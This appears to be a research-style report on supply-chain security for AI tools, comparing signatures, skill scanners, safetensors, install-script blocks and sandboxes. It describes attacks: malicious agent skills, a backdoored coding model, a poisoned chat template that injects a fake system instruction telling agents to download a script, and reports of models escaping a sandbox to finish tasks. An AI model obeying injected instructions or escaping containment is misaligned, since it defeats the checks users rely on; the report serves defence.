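Checking the publisher's signature protects against someone who alters the weights on a mirror site or takes over the publisher's account on a model registry without getting the signing key. It would also protect against the reuse of abandoned names, as Unit 42 did on Hugging Face, if the program loading the model required the original publisher's signature. Pinning a commit gives similar protection for one version, but a signature also lets the user accept the publisher's next version without having to establish its origin from scratch.

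A signature on the weights doesn't show how the publisher trained them. If a publisher trains a coding model to write insecure programs whenever a request mentions a certain bank, the model's files can still be hashed and signed like any others, and the signature will verify. An honest publisher could also train a model on data that an attacker had poisoned, then sign the flawed model in good faith.

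A sceptical user of a software package can follow its attestation to the source code, read the code and perhaps rebuild the package. Hardly anyone can do this with a large model. The publisher may keep the training data private, repeating the training may cost millions of dollars, and two training runs on the same data usually produce slightly different weights. So users often have no independent copy to compare with the signed one.

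Publishers could add a signed list of the datasets and earlier models used in training, which would help users trace a known flaw. But the list wouldn't show that the datasets were clean, and outsiders couldn't easily confirm that it was complete. Users would still have to test a model to learn how it behaves.

### Servers, skills and extensions

A local MCP server on npm or PyPI can carry the same attestations as any other package. For a remote server, the user can check that the web address belongs to a particular company, but not which program is running there.

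Signing tool definitions would prevent third parties, such as a marketplace that copies them, from altering the text that a model reads. It would do little against a silent change by the publisher, who would sign the new text. A stored hash is better for detecting such a change. Signatures are more useful when an organisation trusts a publisher and wants to let routine changes through. The official MCP Registry can't currently provide signed definitions because it doesn't record tool definitions.

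The registry's check on publishers' names makes it difficult to impersonate a company whose domain the user recognises. It does not show that an unfamiliar domain is trustworthy, and registering a domain costs little.

Skills have the least protection, even though most are stored in Git and their authors could sign each saved version. Until skill marketplaces verify publishers' identities, a signature would mostly show that the same unknown person had written two versions of a skill.

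Publishers of editor extensions must wait six months for Microsoft's blue check mark. The wait hinders attackers who keep having to create new accounts, but it also means that honest publishers of new AI tools lack the mark at first. The mark applies to the publisher rather than to a particular version. The malicious Nx Console release appeared under the genuine publisher's name, so a check mark would have looked the same before and after the attack.

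### Which attacks provenance can stop

| Attack | What the attestation would show | Value to a user who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Upload with a stolen registry token, bypassing the build | Nothing, or an unexpected workflow | Stops the attack if genuine releases have attestations |
| Altered copy on a mirror site | A hash that doesn't match the file | Stops the attack |
| Look-alike with its own workflow | The attacker's repository | Stops the attack only if the user knows the right repository |
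| Reused repository name | The expected name | Stops the attack only if the software also checks permanent numbers |
| Malicious code inside the genuine build | The correct repository and workflow | Helps the investigation |
| Stolen control of the release repository | The correct repository and workflow | Helps the investigation |
| Genuine publisher acting maliciously | The correct repository and workflow | Helps the investigation |

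Attestations help with investigations because they record which build produced each file, so a project under attack can list the suspect versions and clear the rest. TanStack's maintainers traced all 84 malicious versions to two failed builds, and had to search 295 packages to confirm which ones were affected. Attestations make such searches faster, but some users have already installed the malware by then.

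How much provenance protects people depends on how many of them check it, and there is little public data on this. The share of downloads that have an attestation would be a more informative measure than the number of packages that have one, because a few popular packages account for most installs. Model registries could report the same figure for signed models, and skill registries could report it for skills with a verified publisher.

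It is harder to find out how many users check that an attestation names the repository they expect the package to come from. npm and PyPI provide attestations separately from packages, so they could compare the number of requests for each. That comparison would overstate how many users make this check, because some requests come from researchers and some software may confirm only that the signature is valid.

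AI agents make automatic checks more important. Bloom estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, or about a dozen a day, excluding dependencies. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) also reports that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the packages exposed by the npm flaw. Bloom benefits commercially from concern about agents, and the package was vulnerable to takeover but not known to be malicious. Still, few developers would look up a dozen repositories by hand every day, so the agent's package manager would have to keep a list of expected sources and block any package that doesn't match.

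## Can scanning tell malicious tools from useful ones?

A malicious file can have an accurate attestation, so somebody still has to inspect what the file does. This is hard because malicious and useful tools often behave alike. A skill that sends email needs the user's mail password and an internet connection, and so does a skill that steals the password. Most evidence on how well inspection works for AI tools concerns skills, because several registries scan them in bulk and researchers have compared the results.

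### Five ways to inspect a skill

The simplest scanners use fixed rules to search a skill's files for patterns, such as a command that downloads a script and runs it. Rules are fast and easy to audit, but they ignore context. Liu and colleagues found that Cisco's skill-scanner flagged a Python function that only prepares a text search as code injection, because one rule matched any function named "compile". The scanner also reported made-up passwords in test files as real leaks.

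Data-flow analysis follows information through a program. A program can have innocent reasons to read a password file or send a message, but it is suspicious if the file's contents end up in the message. This analysis works well within code, but the steps of a skill may be spread across its instructions, settings and scripts. Wang and colleagues designed MalSkills to connect these parts, using a language model to fill in links that ordinary program analysis can't trace.

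A language model can also review the whole skill and judge whether its behaviour fits its stated purpose, which can reduce false alarms. When Wang and colleagues removed the model's final judgement from MalSkills, the share of harmless skills it flagged in a test rose from 5% to 49%. But the model has to read text the attacker wrote, which may mislead it.

Isolated execution means running the skill in a sealed environment and recording what it does. It can produce direct evidence of harm, but only if the harmful behaviour occurs during the test. In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) used it as a second stage after a language-model review of 78 malicious skills. They confirmed harm in only six, although they ran only skills that a registry's scanner had also flagged.

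Human reviewers can weigh all of this evidence and investigate the publisher, but they are slow. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* describes a scan that flagged more than there was time to check by hand.

### What the registries run

| Registry | Automated checks | What they inspect |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Its own fixed rules | Suspicious text and code in the skill's files |
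| ClawHub | VirusTotal | Known malware and the reputation of web addresses |
| ClawHub | SkillSpector, from NVIDIA | Instructions and requested powers, using rules and a language model |
| ClawHub | AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | Whether the code matches the description, using an AI agent |
| SkillMD | Its own rules, SkillSpector and Cisco's skill-scanner | Code patterns, data flow and instructions |
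| skills.sh | Services from Gen Digital, Snyk and Socket | Unclear, because the services are closed |
| Skills Directory | More than 50 fixed rules | Known patterns |
| SkillsMP and skills.rest | None | Nothing |

ClawHub also has ClawScan, which combines scanner results with information about a skill's publisher and history. A language model then labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

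These scanners raise very many alarms. Yang and colleagues collected ClawHub's scan reports on about 85,000 skills and found that SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of them. Either almost half of those skills are dangerous or SkillSpector's advice is often wrong.

### A test of six detectors

Yang and colleagues then tested six detectors. Four were the open-source tools that registries use, and two were community tools that had done well in earlier comparisons. The paper's seven datasets add up to 1,477 skills, of which 886 were malicious and 591 harmless, although its abstract gives the total as 1,147. Real attackers wrote only 243 of the malicious skills, and researchers created the rest for testing.

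Detectors that rely on a language model ran with three different models. The table shows each detector in the setting that gave its highest F1 score. F1 is high only if a detector catches most malicious skills and most of its alarms are right.

| Detector | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter (community) | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | 4.9% | 17.8% |
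| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skillscan-security (community) | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| ClawHub's own rules | 92.6% | 0% |

The best detector overall, skill-vetter, is a skill that guides a coding agent through a security review, but no registry uses it. The best detector in use by a registry is Cisco's skill-scanner, which SkillMD uses but the much better-known ClawHub and skills.sh do not. ClawHub's own rules never flagged a harmless skill, but they caught only 66 of the 886 malicious ones.

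To explain the false alarms, Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings. In 36% of them, the detector had flagged a skill for reading credentials or local settings. One example was clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user. A detector blocked it for sending an API key to ClawCall, the service that had issued the key, which is how such keys are normally used. Another 19% of the findings were for code patterns that an attacker might be able to exploit. Some of these could be real weaknesses, but an author can introduce a weakness through carelessness, without malicious intent.

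Detectors that used fixed rules missed attacks mostly because they failed to recognise the malicious behaviour. Detectors with a language model often recognised it but still let the skill through. Between 64% and 90% of their misses happened because the detector rated the problem as too minor or dismissed it in a later review. For instance, AI-Infra-Guard detected that a financial skill instructed the agent to bias its company valuations, but classified this as a compliance matter rather than a security threat.

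This second kind of failure looks fixable. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address the errors they had found, then tested it on new skills. In one test with GPT-5.4, it flagged 9 of 150 harmless skills, down from about 66, and missed fewer malicious ones. The new instructions made results slightly worse in one of nine tests, with a smaller model. More expensive models did not reliably do better, so careful instructions may matter more than the choice of model.

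Repeating a scan can also change the result. Yang and colleagues ran the language-model detectors three times on the real skills from Liu and colleagues' collection. AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts on 64% of them, and skill-vetter on 33%. The overall scores barely changed, so a registry that looked only at averages would not notice that many individual verdicts were close to chance.

### Scanners that rarely agree

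*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of scanner (VirusTotal, fixed rules and SkillSpector) on 67,453 ClawHub skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, but all three flagged only 468. A single scanner was responsible for 82% of the flagged skills.

Much of the disagreement arises because VirusTotal recognises known malware, while SkillSpector warns about skills that can do a lot or are poorly described. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub labelled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 73% and SkillSpector only 7%. Of those labelled suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. A skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer got SkillSpector's highest risk score, yet ClawHub reasonably labelled it clean because copying notes is its stated purpose.

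Koc and colleagues conclude that registries need several layers of scanning. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs ClawHub, and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their data support the narrower claim that no scanner should decide alone. The data can't show which scanner is right, because ClawHub's labels are also automated and partly depend on the same scanners.

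Scanners also rarely agree about skills on skills.sh. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 of the site's skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402, and all five flagged 33. Reported failure rates can also differ widely for the same scanner. Holzbauer and colleagues report that VirusTotal failed 36% of ClawHub skills in the spring, while Koc and colleagues report 8% at the end of May. Different definitions of a failed scan might explain part of this gap.

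Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners raise false alarms because they examine a skill without the software project it belongs to. For example, a skill that reads database passwords looks alarming on its own, but that behavior is ordinary in a database tool. They had a model compare the skill with its surrounding GitHub project in 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had flagged. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

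This is good evidence that context removes many false alarms, but it doesn't show that 99.48% of the skills were safe. The 15 were cases where the project itself looked suspicious, so the analysis could have missed a malicious skill added to an honest project. The Paperclip skills, for example, were in a copy of a genuine project. Two researchers checked 18 of the flagged projects by hand and found all of them harmless, but a sample of 18 can't rule out a malicious share as high as 15%. The analysis also left out ClawHub, where skills have no surrounding project. The analysis cost about one cent per skill, so registries could easily use it to decide which alarms a person should examine first.

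### Attacks that passed the checks

ClawHub added VirusTotal and ClawScan after the ClawHavoc campaign. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills there that nobody had blocked. Two posed as assistants for the trading website TradingView and installed password-stealing malware on Macs. They used the same kind of fake setup step as hundreds of the ClawHavoc skills, yet one had passed ClawHub's checks and the other had no verdict. JFrog had publicly described a third in March, and it was still available in mid-May. The other two were money-radar and a skill that pooled users' cryptocurrency in a scheme to profit its operator.

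Five cases can't show how often ClawHub's scanning fails, because Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined. Hossain and colleagues report that in their own small test, ClawScan missed 49 of 78 malicious skills and VirusTotal missed 63. Their own system caught all 78 without flagging any of 22 harmless skills, but this result needs independent confirmation. The share of skills labeled vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95% depending on which language model they used as the judge.

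Even an established scanner's detection rate can depend heavily on which malicious skills it is tested on. Guo and colleagues found that VirusTotal's rate differed by 66 percentage points between parts of their collection. It did best on the real attacks, most of which were close copies from one campaign. They also tested package scanners and defences against manipulative prompts. One of these flagged 3,979 of 4,000 harmless skills.

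Authors of malware adapt to scanners, so a detection rate measured on last year's attacks may not hold for next year's.

### How often is an alarm right?

A detector's error rates don't reveal how often its alarms are right. That also depends on how common malicious skills are, which statisticians call the base rate:

share of alarms that are right = malicious skills caught ÷ (malicious skills caught + harmless skills flagged)

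Liu and colleagues found 157 malicious skills among 98,380, and Koi found 341 among 2,857 on ClawHub. The table applies the error rates from Yang and colleagues' test to both sets of skills.

| | 157 in 98,380 | 341 in 2,857 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills that skill-scanner catches | 149 | 324 |
| Harmless skills that it flags | About 17,500 | About 450 |
| **Share of its alarms that are right** | **0.85%** | **42%** |
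| Share of skill-vetter's alarms that are right | 2.3% | 67% |

In the larger collection, a registry that automatically blocked everything skill-scanner flagged would remove about 118 skills for each malicious one. Honest publishers would probably leave, or the registry would soon turn the blocking off, so a flag here is only a reason for someone to examine the skill more closely.

Automatic blocking would have been easier to defend on ClawHub during ClawHavoc, at least as a temporary measure, because malicious skills were more common there. It would have stopped 324 of the 341 malicious skills. But it would still have blocked more than one in six harmless skills, the same proportion as in the larger collection, so it would have been just as unfair to honest publishers.

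About 0.8% of the ClawHub skills that passed the scan would still have been malicious, five times the share among *unscanned* skills in the larger collection.

Both base rates are uncertain. Under Yang and colleagues' new labels, 95 skills in the larger collection remain clearly malicious, which would lower the share of correct alarms to about 0.5%. But Liu and colleagues may have missed many attacks, which would raise that share. On ClawHub, the *ClawdPwned* audit found only 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556. At that rate, about 9% of alarms would be correct, instead of 42%. Using ClawHub's own labels from the end of May, which mark 206 of 67,453 skills as malicious, the share would be 1.6%.

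Error rates measured in a test may not hold in a real registry, but skill-scanner's seem to. Holzbauer and colleagues report that it flagged 14% of skills on skills.sh and 17% on ClawHub, close to the 17.8% of harmless skills it flagged in the test. Liu and colleagues estimated that at most 1.1% of its alarms in their collection were correct when it used only its fixed rules.

MalSkills raised far fewer false alarms in the field than its test suggested. It had flagged 5% of harmless skills in the test, a rate that would have produced about 7,500 false alarms among the 150,108 skills that Wang and colleagues later scanned. It raised only 220, or about 0.15%, alongside 400 alarms that the reviewers confirmed. Skill-scanner would need roughly that false-alarm rate for half its alarms in the larger collection to be right. Useful automatic detection therefore seems possible, although nobody knows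 how many malicious skills MalSkills missed.

A perfect score in a small test can mislead too. ClawHub's own rules flagged none of 591 harmless skills, but their false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.5%. Among 98,000 skills, the rules could therefore wrongly block up to 500 while catching about 12 malicious ones.

Many registries avoid the problem by showing warnings instead of blocking tools. ClawHub labels 37.8% of its skills suspicious and only 0.3% malicious. Users who see a warning on more than a third of listings will probably learn to ignore it, and agents may never consider it. Hossain and colleagues describe a supposed update tool that two scanners had marked as suspicious. Their agent ran it anyway and tried to install an unrelated trading program. The attempt failed only because the agent lacked administrator rights.

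### Trusted reporters and quarantine

PyPI staff can quarantine a project, a step between warning users and deleting it. Quarantine stops people from installing the project but keeps its files, so staff can restore it if the report was wrong. Reports from trusted reporters can trigger a quarantine automatically, as they did for the malicious telnyx package. These reporters have a record of accurate reports and normally look at a suspicious package before reporting it.

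Even a quick human check can greatly increase the share of quarantined skills that are malicious. Suppose reporters examined all of skill-scanner's alarms in the larger collection, and each recognised 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly reported 1% of the harmless ones. If one report were enough for quarantine, about 45% of the quarantined skills would be malicious. If the registry required two reporters to agree, and they made their mistakes independently, about 99% would be. In practice their mistakes would overlap, especially if they used the same scanner, but the gain would still be large.

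The main burden of scanning is the time people spend checking alarms. Scanning all 98,380 skills with the cheapest model in Yang and colleagues' test would cost about $40, but checking the 17,600 or so alarms would take more than 2,900 hours if each took ten minutes. Keeping up with new skills would take less time. ClawHub was growing by about 350 skills a day in 2026, so skill-scanner would raise roughly 60 alarms a day on new skills, which would take ten hours to check. Updates to existing skills would add to that, but the work still looks manageable for a registry with a few paid reviewers or some help from security companies.

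Skill registries would benefit from copying this system. Security companies already report malicious skills to them, and automatic quarantine could cut the response time from hours, as in the Paperclip case, to minutes. It might also have stopped the skill that Unit 42 found still available two months after JFrog described it, though it is unclear whether JFrog had reported it to ClawHub.

### Curated lists

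A curated list contains only tools that somebody has examined and approved. A company might keep one for its developers, or an AI company might publish one for its agent. Reviewers have to examine only the tools that people want, instead of everything that strangers upload. Wrongly rejecting a harmless tool also does less damage, because leaving it off a list is an inconvenience, while blocking it from a public registry can cut off its existing users.

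The case for open registries is that curators are slow and can't foresee every need. A developer who wants a tool released yesterday, or a skill for an obscure accounting program, won't find it on a short list. If the list is too short, developers will copy tools from elsewhere and lose the protection of both the list and the registry's scanners. A list also has to pin each tool to the version its reviewers saw.

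There is very little evidence on how much safer curated lists are. Liu and colleagues left official curated collections out of their study. Wang and colleagues used the same detector on registries with different rules, which allows a rough comparison. They confirmed malicious skills in 0.07% of listings on Skills Directory, which moderates submissions, and in about 0.6% on ClawHub. But the rate on skills.sh was 0.02%, even though its publishers don't need an account. Attackers' preferences may explain more of these differences than the registries' checks do.

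A curated list still looks better for a company, because its developers probably need a few dozen tools rather than a hundred thousand. Public registries would lose most of what they offer if they listed only curated tools, so they need scanners to flag suspicious uploads and people to decide what to do about them.

A study could settle the value of curated lists by comparing the number of malicious installs per 100,000 installs between developers who use a list and similar developers who use an open registry with scanning. A large company could randomly assign teams to the two groups. Reviewers would later examine everything the teams had installed, including tools that registries had since removed, without knowing which group each tool came from. Malicious tools that developers in the list group installed from outside the list would count toward that group's total.

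The study would have to be large to show that a list of skills is safer than a random selection. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, a random thousand would contain none about one time in five, so finding none in a list of a thousand is only weak evidence that the list is safer. Researchers would need to find none among roughly 1,900 to be confident that it is.

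## Does restricting a tool protect more than checking it?

Scanners and reviewers miss some malicious tools, and over many installs a small miss rate adds up. In Yang and colleagues' test, Cisco's skill-scanner missed 4.9% of malicious skills. Suppose a company's 1,000 developers each install 50 random skills that skill-scanner has passed. If malicious skills are as rare as in Liu and colleagues' collection, about five developers would install a malicious one. If they are as common as Koi found on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign, about 330 would.

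Supporters of restriction conclude that a company should expect some malicious tools to get in and limit what they can reach. Running a tool in a container without cloud keys protects those keys even from malware that nobody has seen before.

### Why opening a model can run code

Python runs the instructions in a pickle file on a small built-in interpreter. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that the dangerous instructions are one that imports a function by name and another that calls it with arguments stored in the file. An ordinary model file uses them to rebuild the model's parts. An attacker can instead name the function that runs operating system commands and supply a command that downloads malware. Python runs the command while reading the file, before the program receives the model. The rest of the file can contain a working model, so the user may notice nothing wrong.

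A safetensors file has no instructions of this kind. It starts with a header that lists each array's name, number type, dimensions and position in the file, and sometimes includes a few text notes. The rest is numbers, which the loader copies into memory. Unless the loader has a bug, the file cannot make it import or call a function. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) concludes that this design prevents code execution entirely.

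A compromise is to keep pickle but refuse unfamiliar functions. According to Hive Security, PyTorch has done this by default since version 2.6. But *PickleBall* (2025), a loader of this type, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models in its evaluation, including 36 of the 51 models in YOLO, a family that finds objects in images. People who need a rejected model will be tempted to turn the protection off.

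A model download can be dangerous even when its weights are safe, because other files come with them. In November 2026, JFrog found a fake Llama model with a settings file that pointed to the attacker's Python code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains that the code ran before any weights loaded if the user had allowed the model's own code to run. The attacker's next model had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. An AI agent had built the malware, and a test run stole the agent's own API key. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

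Most chat models also come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes two attackers who misused templates in GGUF, a format for running models on one's own computer. One hid a Windows remote-control program after the weights, in a part of the file that the loader doesn't read. The attacker later changed the template so that the model would start every answer with a command to unpack the program, hoping users would run the command. The other attacker's template responded to a trigger phrase by inserting a fake system instruction for an agent to download and run a script.

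Safetensors would prevent the hidden program because its loader rejects files with extra bytes. The fake instruction would still be possible, because a safetensors model keeps its chat template in a separate file.

### How many models are dangerous?

Publishers of new models seem to be moving away from pickle. *PickleBall* reported in 2025 that 21% of Hugging Face models with at least 1,000 monthly downloads came only as pickles, and that people downloaded pickle-only models more than 400 million times a month. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickles in 929, or 9.3%. Their count includes any repository that contains a pickle, so the share of new models that come only as pickles is probably lower. The older models remain available, however. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model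 Hosting* suggests much less progress, reporting that only 6.6% of models use safetensors, but that figure may include many old or obscure models that hardly anyone downloads.

The number of malicious models is harder to establish. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI scanned more than four million models and identified about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3%. These issues are scanner warnings, not confirmed malware. Hugging Face's scanner labelled 21 of the pickle files in Qin and colleagues' collection unsafe, but the researchers appear to have counted all 21 as harmless in their tests.

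Confirmed cases are much rarer. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Düzgün calls these downloads victims in the title but acknowledges in the article that downloads are not people. The scan covered only attacks specific to GGUF, so it provides little evidence about pickles. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes one pickle that read sensitive files and environment variables as soon as it was opened. Hugging Face had flagged it as unsafe but still offered it for download.

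Even if malicious models are this rare, choosing safetensors makes sense because it takes almost no effort when the publisher offers it. Scanning pickles is more trouble because scanners can flag harmless models. Hugging Face's scanner wrongly flagged a quarter of the harmless models in one of Qin and colleagues' tests. Their own tool wrongly flagged only 0.7% in a later test and missed none of 92 malicious models, but people who use safetensors weights don't need such an accurate scanner.

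### Blocking installation scripts

Attackers can first run code from a package when it is installed. GitHub explains that installation scripts let them steal credentials before anyone uses the package. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found 219 new malicious packages on PyPI in three months, of which 94.4% attacked during installation and 4.2% on import. npm's new block doesn't cover Python packages, but pip users can get much of the same protection by accepting only prebuilt packages.

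The block shouldn't cause developers much trouble. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors* (2026) cites earlier research that found that only 2.2% of npm packages had installation scripts and that the average package relied on 79 others. At that rate, installing a typical package would bring in about two packages with scripts, which a developer could reasonably review. An application with 1,000 dependencies would have about 22. The developer approves scripts package by package, and npm saves the decisions in the project's settings, so colleagues don't have to repeat the work.

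npm 12 also stops fetching dependencies directly from Git repositories or web addresses unless the developer allows it. According to GitHub (2026), a Git dependency could include a settings file that replaced the Git program itself, which let an attacker run code even with scripts turned off.

None of this stops malware that runs only after installation. On July 14, 2026, a week after npm 12 came out, attackers published five malicious versions of packages from AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing how programs exchange messages. Microsoft (2026) reports that the code ran when a program imported a package, so blocking installation scripts had no effect. The malicious LiteLLM 1.82.8 didn't need an installation script either, because it ran whenever Python started. In *npm v12 Lifecycle Script Limits*, Checkmarx expects more attackers to move their code out of installation scripts.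 It also warns that annoyed developers may approve every script with a single command, and that an attacker who takes over an approved package can use its approved script.

The block is still worth having. A build server that downloads a package but never imports it would escape malware like that in the AsyncAPI case, and any gap between installation and first use gives scanners more time. But the block delays the malware without limiting what it can reach once it runs.

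### Isolated environments

A sandbox also constrains code that runs on import or when an agent uses a skill. It has to limit both file and network access. Anthropic points out that an agent with open network access could send out any SSH keys it can read, while an agent that can change any file could alter the system to get network access.

*NodeShield* (2025) limits what packages can do while a Node.js program (JavaScript that runs outside a browser) is running. In laboratory tests, it stopped 98.51% of real supply chain attacks. But these attacks were already known, and the attackers had no reason to prepare for NodeShield.

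Many developers run agents without this protection. NCC Group, a security company, notes that some coding agents leave their sandbox off by default, and that sandboxes work differently across operating systems. A local MCP server that starts as a separate program may also run outside the agent's sandbox, so developers have to check what their sandbox covers.

Choosing the right limits for a skill is also hard. Li and colleagues argue that because skills don't have to declare what access they need, neither a user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a sandbox is strict enough. OpenAI's plugins for ChatGPT, introduced in 2023, had to declare their access. A plugin ran on its provider's computers, could make only the requests listed in its description, and had to pass a review. But writing one required programming, and plugins couldn't describe complicated tasks. Few people used them, and OpenAI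 shut them down in April 2024. Skills succeeded partly because they dropped these limits, so restoring them has to avoid making skills as inconvenient as plugins were.

Even a short list of permitted websites can let stolen data out. The malicious models that JFrog found sent stolen data to Hugging Face, which developers have to allow if they download models there. A rule that permits the whole site doesn't distinguish the developer's account from the attacker's. The agent may also get around the limits. Anthropic has seen its models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task, so a sandbox has to contain the agent as well as the tool.

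### What prompts and sandboxes have achieved

Many agents ask the user before they run a command. For MCP servers, Gaire and colleagues describe this approval as the main defence and often the only one. It appears to be weak. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, but people also approve dangerous ones. Hyrax reports that participants in Anthropic's test blocked only 143 of 1,053 disguised dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

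In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most subscribers to Claude Code. An AI classifier now judges each action in place of the user. In the same test, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It is a better check than a tired person, but it still lets about one in nine through, and the restrictions around the agent determine what those commands can reach.

Anthropic also reports that serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The company sells the product, and people who chose auto mode may have given it different tasks. Both modes check the agent's actions, so the figures don't show what restriction adds.

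Published figures on sandboxes measure how much they reduce interruptions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions inside the permitted area. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that its agents stop 40% less often in a sandbox. No one appears to have published a count of the thefts that sandboxes have prevented on developers' machines.

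Fewer prompts might still improve security indirectly. If a session would have had 60 prompts, an 84% reduction would leave about ten, well below the number at which people in Anthropic's test had almost stopped blocking anything. We don't know whether people would read those ten more carefully, but Anthropic could find out by repeating its test with sandboxed agents.

### One malicious skill on two machines

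A malicious skill might write release notes as advertised, while its script also searches for credentials and sends them to the attacker's website. One developer runs it on a laptop that holds all of their keys. A colleague runs it in a container that holds a copy of one project and a one-hour GitHub token that can read and change only that project. The container can connect only to GitHub and to a program outside it that holds the model key and passes requests to the AI model.

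The malware in the AsyncAPI packages shows what such a script might look for. Microsoft found that it contained code to search for saved browser passwords, common credential files and more than 100 environment variables, though this code was switched off in that release.

| What the script looks for | On the laptop | In the container |
|---|---|---|
| SSH keys | Access to the company's servers | None present |
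| Cloud keys | Access to databases and paid computing | None present |
| npm publishing token | Power to release malicious versions of the developer's packages | None present |
| Model API key | Paid use of the developer's account | None present |
| Browser passwords | Access to mail and other accounts | None present |
| GitHub token | Every project the developer can change | One project, for up to an hour |
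| Source code | Every project on the disk | One project |

In the container, the script can't connect to the attacker's website. A better-prepared attacker would include a token for their own GitHub account and upload the stolen code there. To prevent this, the program outside the container would also have to handle GitHub requests and allow only the colleague's project.

The stolen token works for only an hour, but the script could immediately use it to add malicious code to the project, and that code would remain after the token expired. The code might then reach the colleague's own laptop with the next update. A read-only token would prevent this, as would requiring a second person to approve every change.

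Credential expiry helps most when attackers collect credentials and use them later. After LiteLLM's second takeover, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within four and a half hours of the upload. Some one-hour credentials would have expired by then. Expiry helps much less against malware that uses credentials immediately, like the code that used TanStack's short-lived publishing credentials during the build.

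Narrow credentials also limit the harm from honest mistakes. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills and found 83 that were malicious and 437 that exposed credentials through carelessness. The most common mistake was printing a key while debugging. Agents usually pass a script's printed output to the model, so the key becomes part of the conversation, where someone can retrieve it by asking. A scanner that looks only for malicious intent would not flag these skills, but a key that covers one project and expires in an hour does much less harm if it leaks.

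### When the task needs the access

Isolation is hardest when the agent's job requires valuable access. Suppose a developer wants an agent to read bug reports in the company's mail, fix the code and reply to customers. The agent needs the mailbox, the source code and a key to change it. A malicious skill can misuse all three without leaving the sandbox. The email skill that Liu and colleagues described copied every message to the attacker. That skill and the postmark-mcp server both did their harm through mail access that users had deliberately given them.

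The developer can divide the access into smaller pieces. A separate program could hold the mail password and let the agent read only messages sent to the bug-report address. It could accept the agent's drafts but require a person to send them, and refuse to add recipients who weren't in the original conversation. Anthropic does something similar for Git in the online version of Claude Code, where a program outside the sandbox holds the credentials and checks which branch the agent is trying to change.

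Restricting a tool takes work and makes it less convenient. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new ability needs configuring. A person who has to approve 200 drafts a day will probably stop reading them, just as people stop reading permission prompts. The extra step is easy to justify for a company that handles a few sensitive reports a week.

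When a tool needs to make payments, limiting how much it can spend can still reduce losses. Unit 42 describes letssendit, a skill that had agents send cryptocurrency to its operator's wallet for a joint purchase of a new token. The operator planned to buy first, at the lowest price. Users had installed the skill to make payments, so a sandbox that blocked payments would have made it useless. But a wallet containing only $20 would have limited each user's loss to that amount.

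Some harm requires no valuable access. The money-radar skill only had to read a list of products and give advice, so withholding the user's keys would not have changed its recommendations. A model trained to write insecure code can likewise come as a safetensors file and run in a container without stealing anything. The damage starts when the company puts that code into its product, so preventing it depends on someone reviewing or testing the code first.
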